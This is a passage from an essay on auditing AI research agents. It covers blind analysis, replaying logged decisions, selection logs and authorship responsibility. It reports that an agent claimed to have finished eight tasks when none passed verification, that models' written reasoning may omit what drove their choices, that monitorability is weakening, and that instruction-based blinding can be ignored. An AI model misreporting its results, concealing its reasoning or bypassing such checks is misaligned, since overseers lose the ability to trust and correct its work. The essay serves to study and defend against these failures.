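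Using a different language model provides only limited independence. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four companies the text of about 100 papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. They scored the answers' similarity on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. For the materials papers, repeated answers from one model scored 0.72, and answers from different companies' models scored 0.64. Ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, compared with 3.6 for ten hypotheses from ten models.

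Some of this similarity is inevitable because all the answers about a paper concern the same subject. The test also covered only the hypotheses the models proposed, not the experiments they would run or how they would interpret the results. The similarity is still a reason to include people or a system that works differently, such as a statistical program that uses a different model class.

JFC has several reviewer agents, and one of them judges the physics without seeing the system's methods, checklists or earlier reviews. This keeps it from following the others' reasoning. But every agent in JFC runs on the same model, so the reviewers may share the blind spots of the agent they are reviewing.

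Replication with fresh choices is usually the step that takes the most resources, because it repeats the whole project. So far, outsiders have mostly used less demanding checks on research agents' work. The chemists who challenged the A-Lab reanalysed its existing measurements, and the community of 936 agents reran one another's code. Neither approach can substitute for experiments that nobody ran.

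### Blind analysis

JFC has agents use blind analysis, which physicists use to guard against Birge's stopping problem. The agents first develop an analysis using simulated data, without looking at the real data in the region where a signal would appear. They then run it on a random 10% of those data, and the system stops until a person approves the full analysis, asks for changes or ends the project. Estimates from a tenth of the data have errors about 3.2 times as large, so a signal of five standard deviations in the full data would typically be only 1.6 in the sample. The sample is enough to reveal a serious malfunction but gives the agents little they could use to steer the analysis toward a particular result.

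The blinding relies on a standing instruction not to open the data before approval. A locked file would be safer, because a model can misunderstand or ignore an instruction. Many of these measurements also had published answers already, which the agents might remember from training or find in the literature. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a similar precaution in a study of particle decay. The researchers told their agent not to adjust its analysis towards the published values, and allowed numerical conclusions only from fixed scripts run on fixed inputs. They do not claim that an agent can certify a complete analysis by itself.

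An agent that chooses each experiment based on the last one must see some of its results, but it can work without knowing which answer would support its hypothesis. In the battery example, the staff could label the coated and uncoated batteries A and B without telling the agent which is which. The agent could still look for the conditions where A and B differ most, but it could not favour the coating when deciding which batteries were faulty.

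Blinding requires little more than some extra labelling and slower troubleshooting. It can fail if the agent guesses the key, perhaps because one group consistently lasts longer at room temperature. Like registration, blinding doesn't add data in regions of the design space that have none.

### Why the agent's reasons are weak evidence

Asking the agent why it chose each experiment, or reading the reasoning that many models write before they act, would take much less work. But the written reasoning may leave out what led to the choice, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned about the models of the time.

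The problem may be getting worse. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's findings on two indirect measures: how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and how much it can control what its written reasoning contains. Some model improvements raise the first and some kinds of training raise the second, which suggests that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

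Even an honest explanation would not have exposed the error about the coating, because the agent's mistake lay in an experiment it had no reason to mention. The agent could truthfully have written that it chose room temperature because the results there were the most promising.

An agent's reports of success also need checking. Ding and colleagues cite a test in which an agent that relied on prompts alone claimed to have completed all eight of its tasks, although none had passed verification. After the developers required the agent to pass checks before claiming completion, its claims matched the verification results.

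Replaying a decision gives better evidence than asking the agent to explain it. An auditor can restore the agent's state from the log, change one thing and run the choice again. For instance, they might reverse the early results so that the coating looks harmful at room temperature, then see whether the agent still chooses to test at that temperature. This takes some computing time but no laboratory work. It requires access to the same version of the model, which the company may have withdrawn by the time of the audit.

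### What current systems leave unchecked

Developers of research systems rarely release enough for such a replay. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems, mostly in computing and machine learning. Developers had released the code for 20 of them, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 9. For 16, they had disclosed how many attempts were made and how the reported result was selected.

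The last figure is uncertain because a second person, who classified ten of the systems from their abstracts, agreed with the first on this point in only 60% of cases, compared with 90% for released materials. The figure also concerns the selection of results, so a system could meet the standard without recording which experiments it had considered and rejected.

Nine of the 24 systems used their results to choose what to do next. In seven, the feedback was an internal score or a similar measure of success, and for one the released material did not show how the feedback worked. Only CAMEO, a materials system from 2020 that predates language-model agents, used an outside check, physical measurements, to choose its next experiment. With such measurements, a system at least does not score its own results, though it may still choose its data poorly. Ding and colleagues recommend preregistration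 and independent reviewers but did not count how many systems had either.

The steps of an audit have reached different stages.

| Step | Tried with research agents | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Selection log | Logs of decisions and failures | Logs with the probability of each choice |
| Registration | Preregistrations written by an agent | A central repository for AI-generated hypotheses |
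| Random check sample | Random choices mixed into simulated research | Scoring a laboratory agent's conclusions on a separate random sample |
| Adversarial experiments | Falsification tests on databases and in simulations | Physical experiments designed to refute an agent's claim |
| Replication | Reanalysis of data and code by outsiders or other agents | Routine replication with freshly chosen experiments |
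| Blind analysis | Blinding by instruction, with human approval | Blinding that the agent cannot bypass |

The log is the obvious first step for a laboratory with little money, because most of the other steps depend on it and nobody can reconstruct it later. The random check sample is the best general test for regions the agent has neglected. An adversary who knows the field is worth adding where a mistake would be dangerous, because a random sample of affordable size will miss small regions.

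### Responsibility and existing rules

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. The scientists who use them must oversee them carefully, disclose what they did, and answer questions about the work. Without a selection log, a scientist would find it hard to answer those questions. If a customer's battery failed in the cold, for example, the scientist could not explain why nobody had tested it at low temperatures.

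The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay that warns of a "responsibility gap", in which no particular person is accountable for an agent's errors. The essay suggests that institutions may need specialists to validate AI-assisted work, and that automation of funding and publication decisions may need strict limits. An independent specialist could audit an agent's choice of data, but only if the laboratory were required to hand over its records.

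Existing rules mostly cover other matters, and the three described here do not require a record of how an agent chose its experiments. Since 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has held that AI tools cannot be authors and that researchers must disclose using them. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year and said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially written. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

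Vaccaro asks conferences, journals and funding agencies to make preregistration standard for experiments on AI agents. These institutions could set similar conditions for experiments that AI agents run. The leading medical journals set such a condition in 2005, when they began to refuse clinical trials that had not been registered in advance. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, rose from 13,153 to 22,714.
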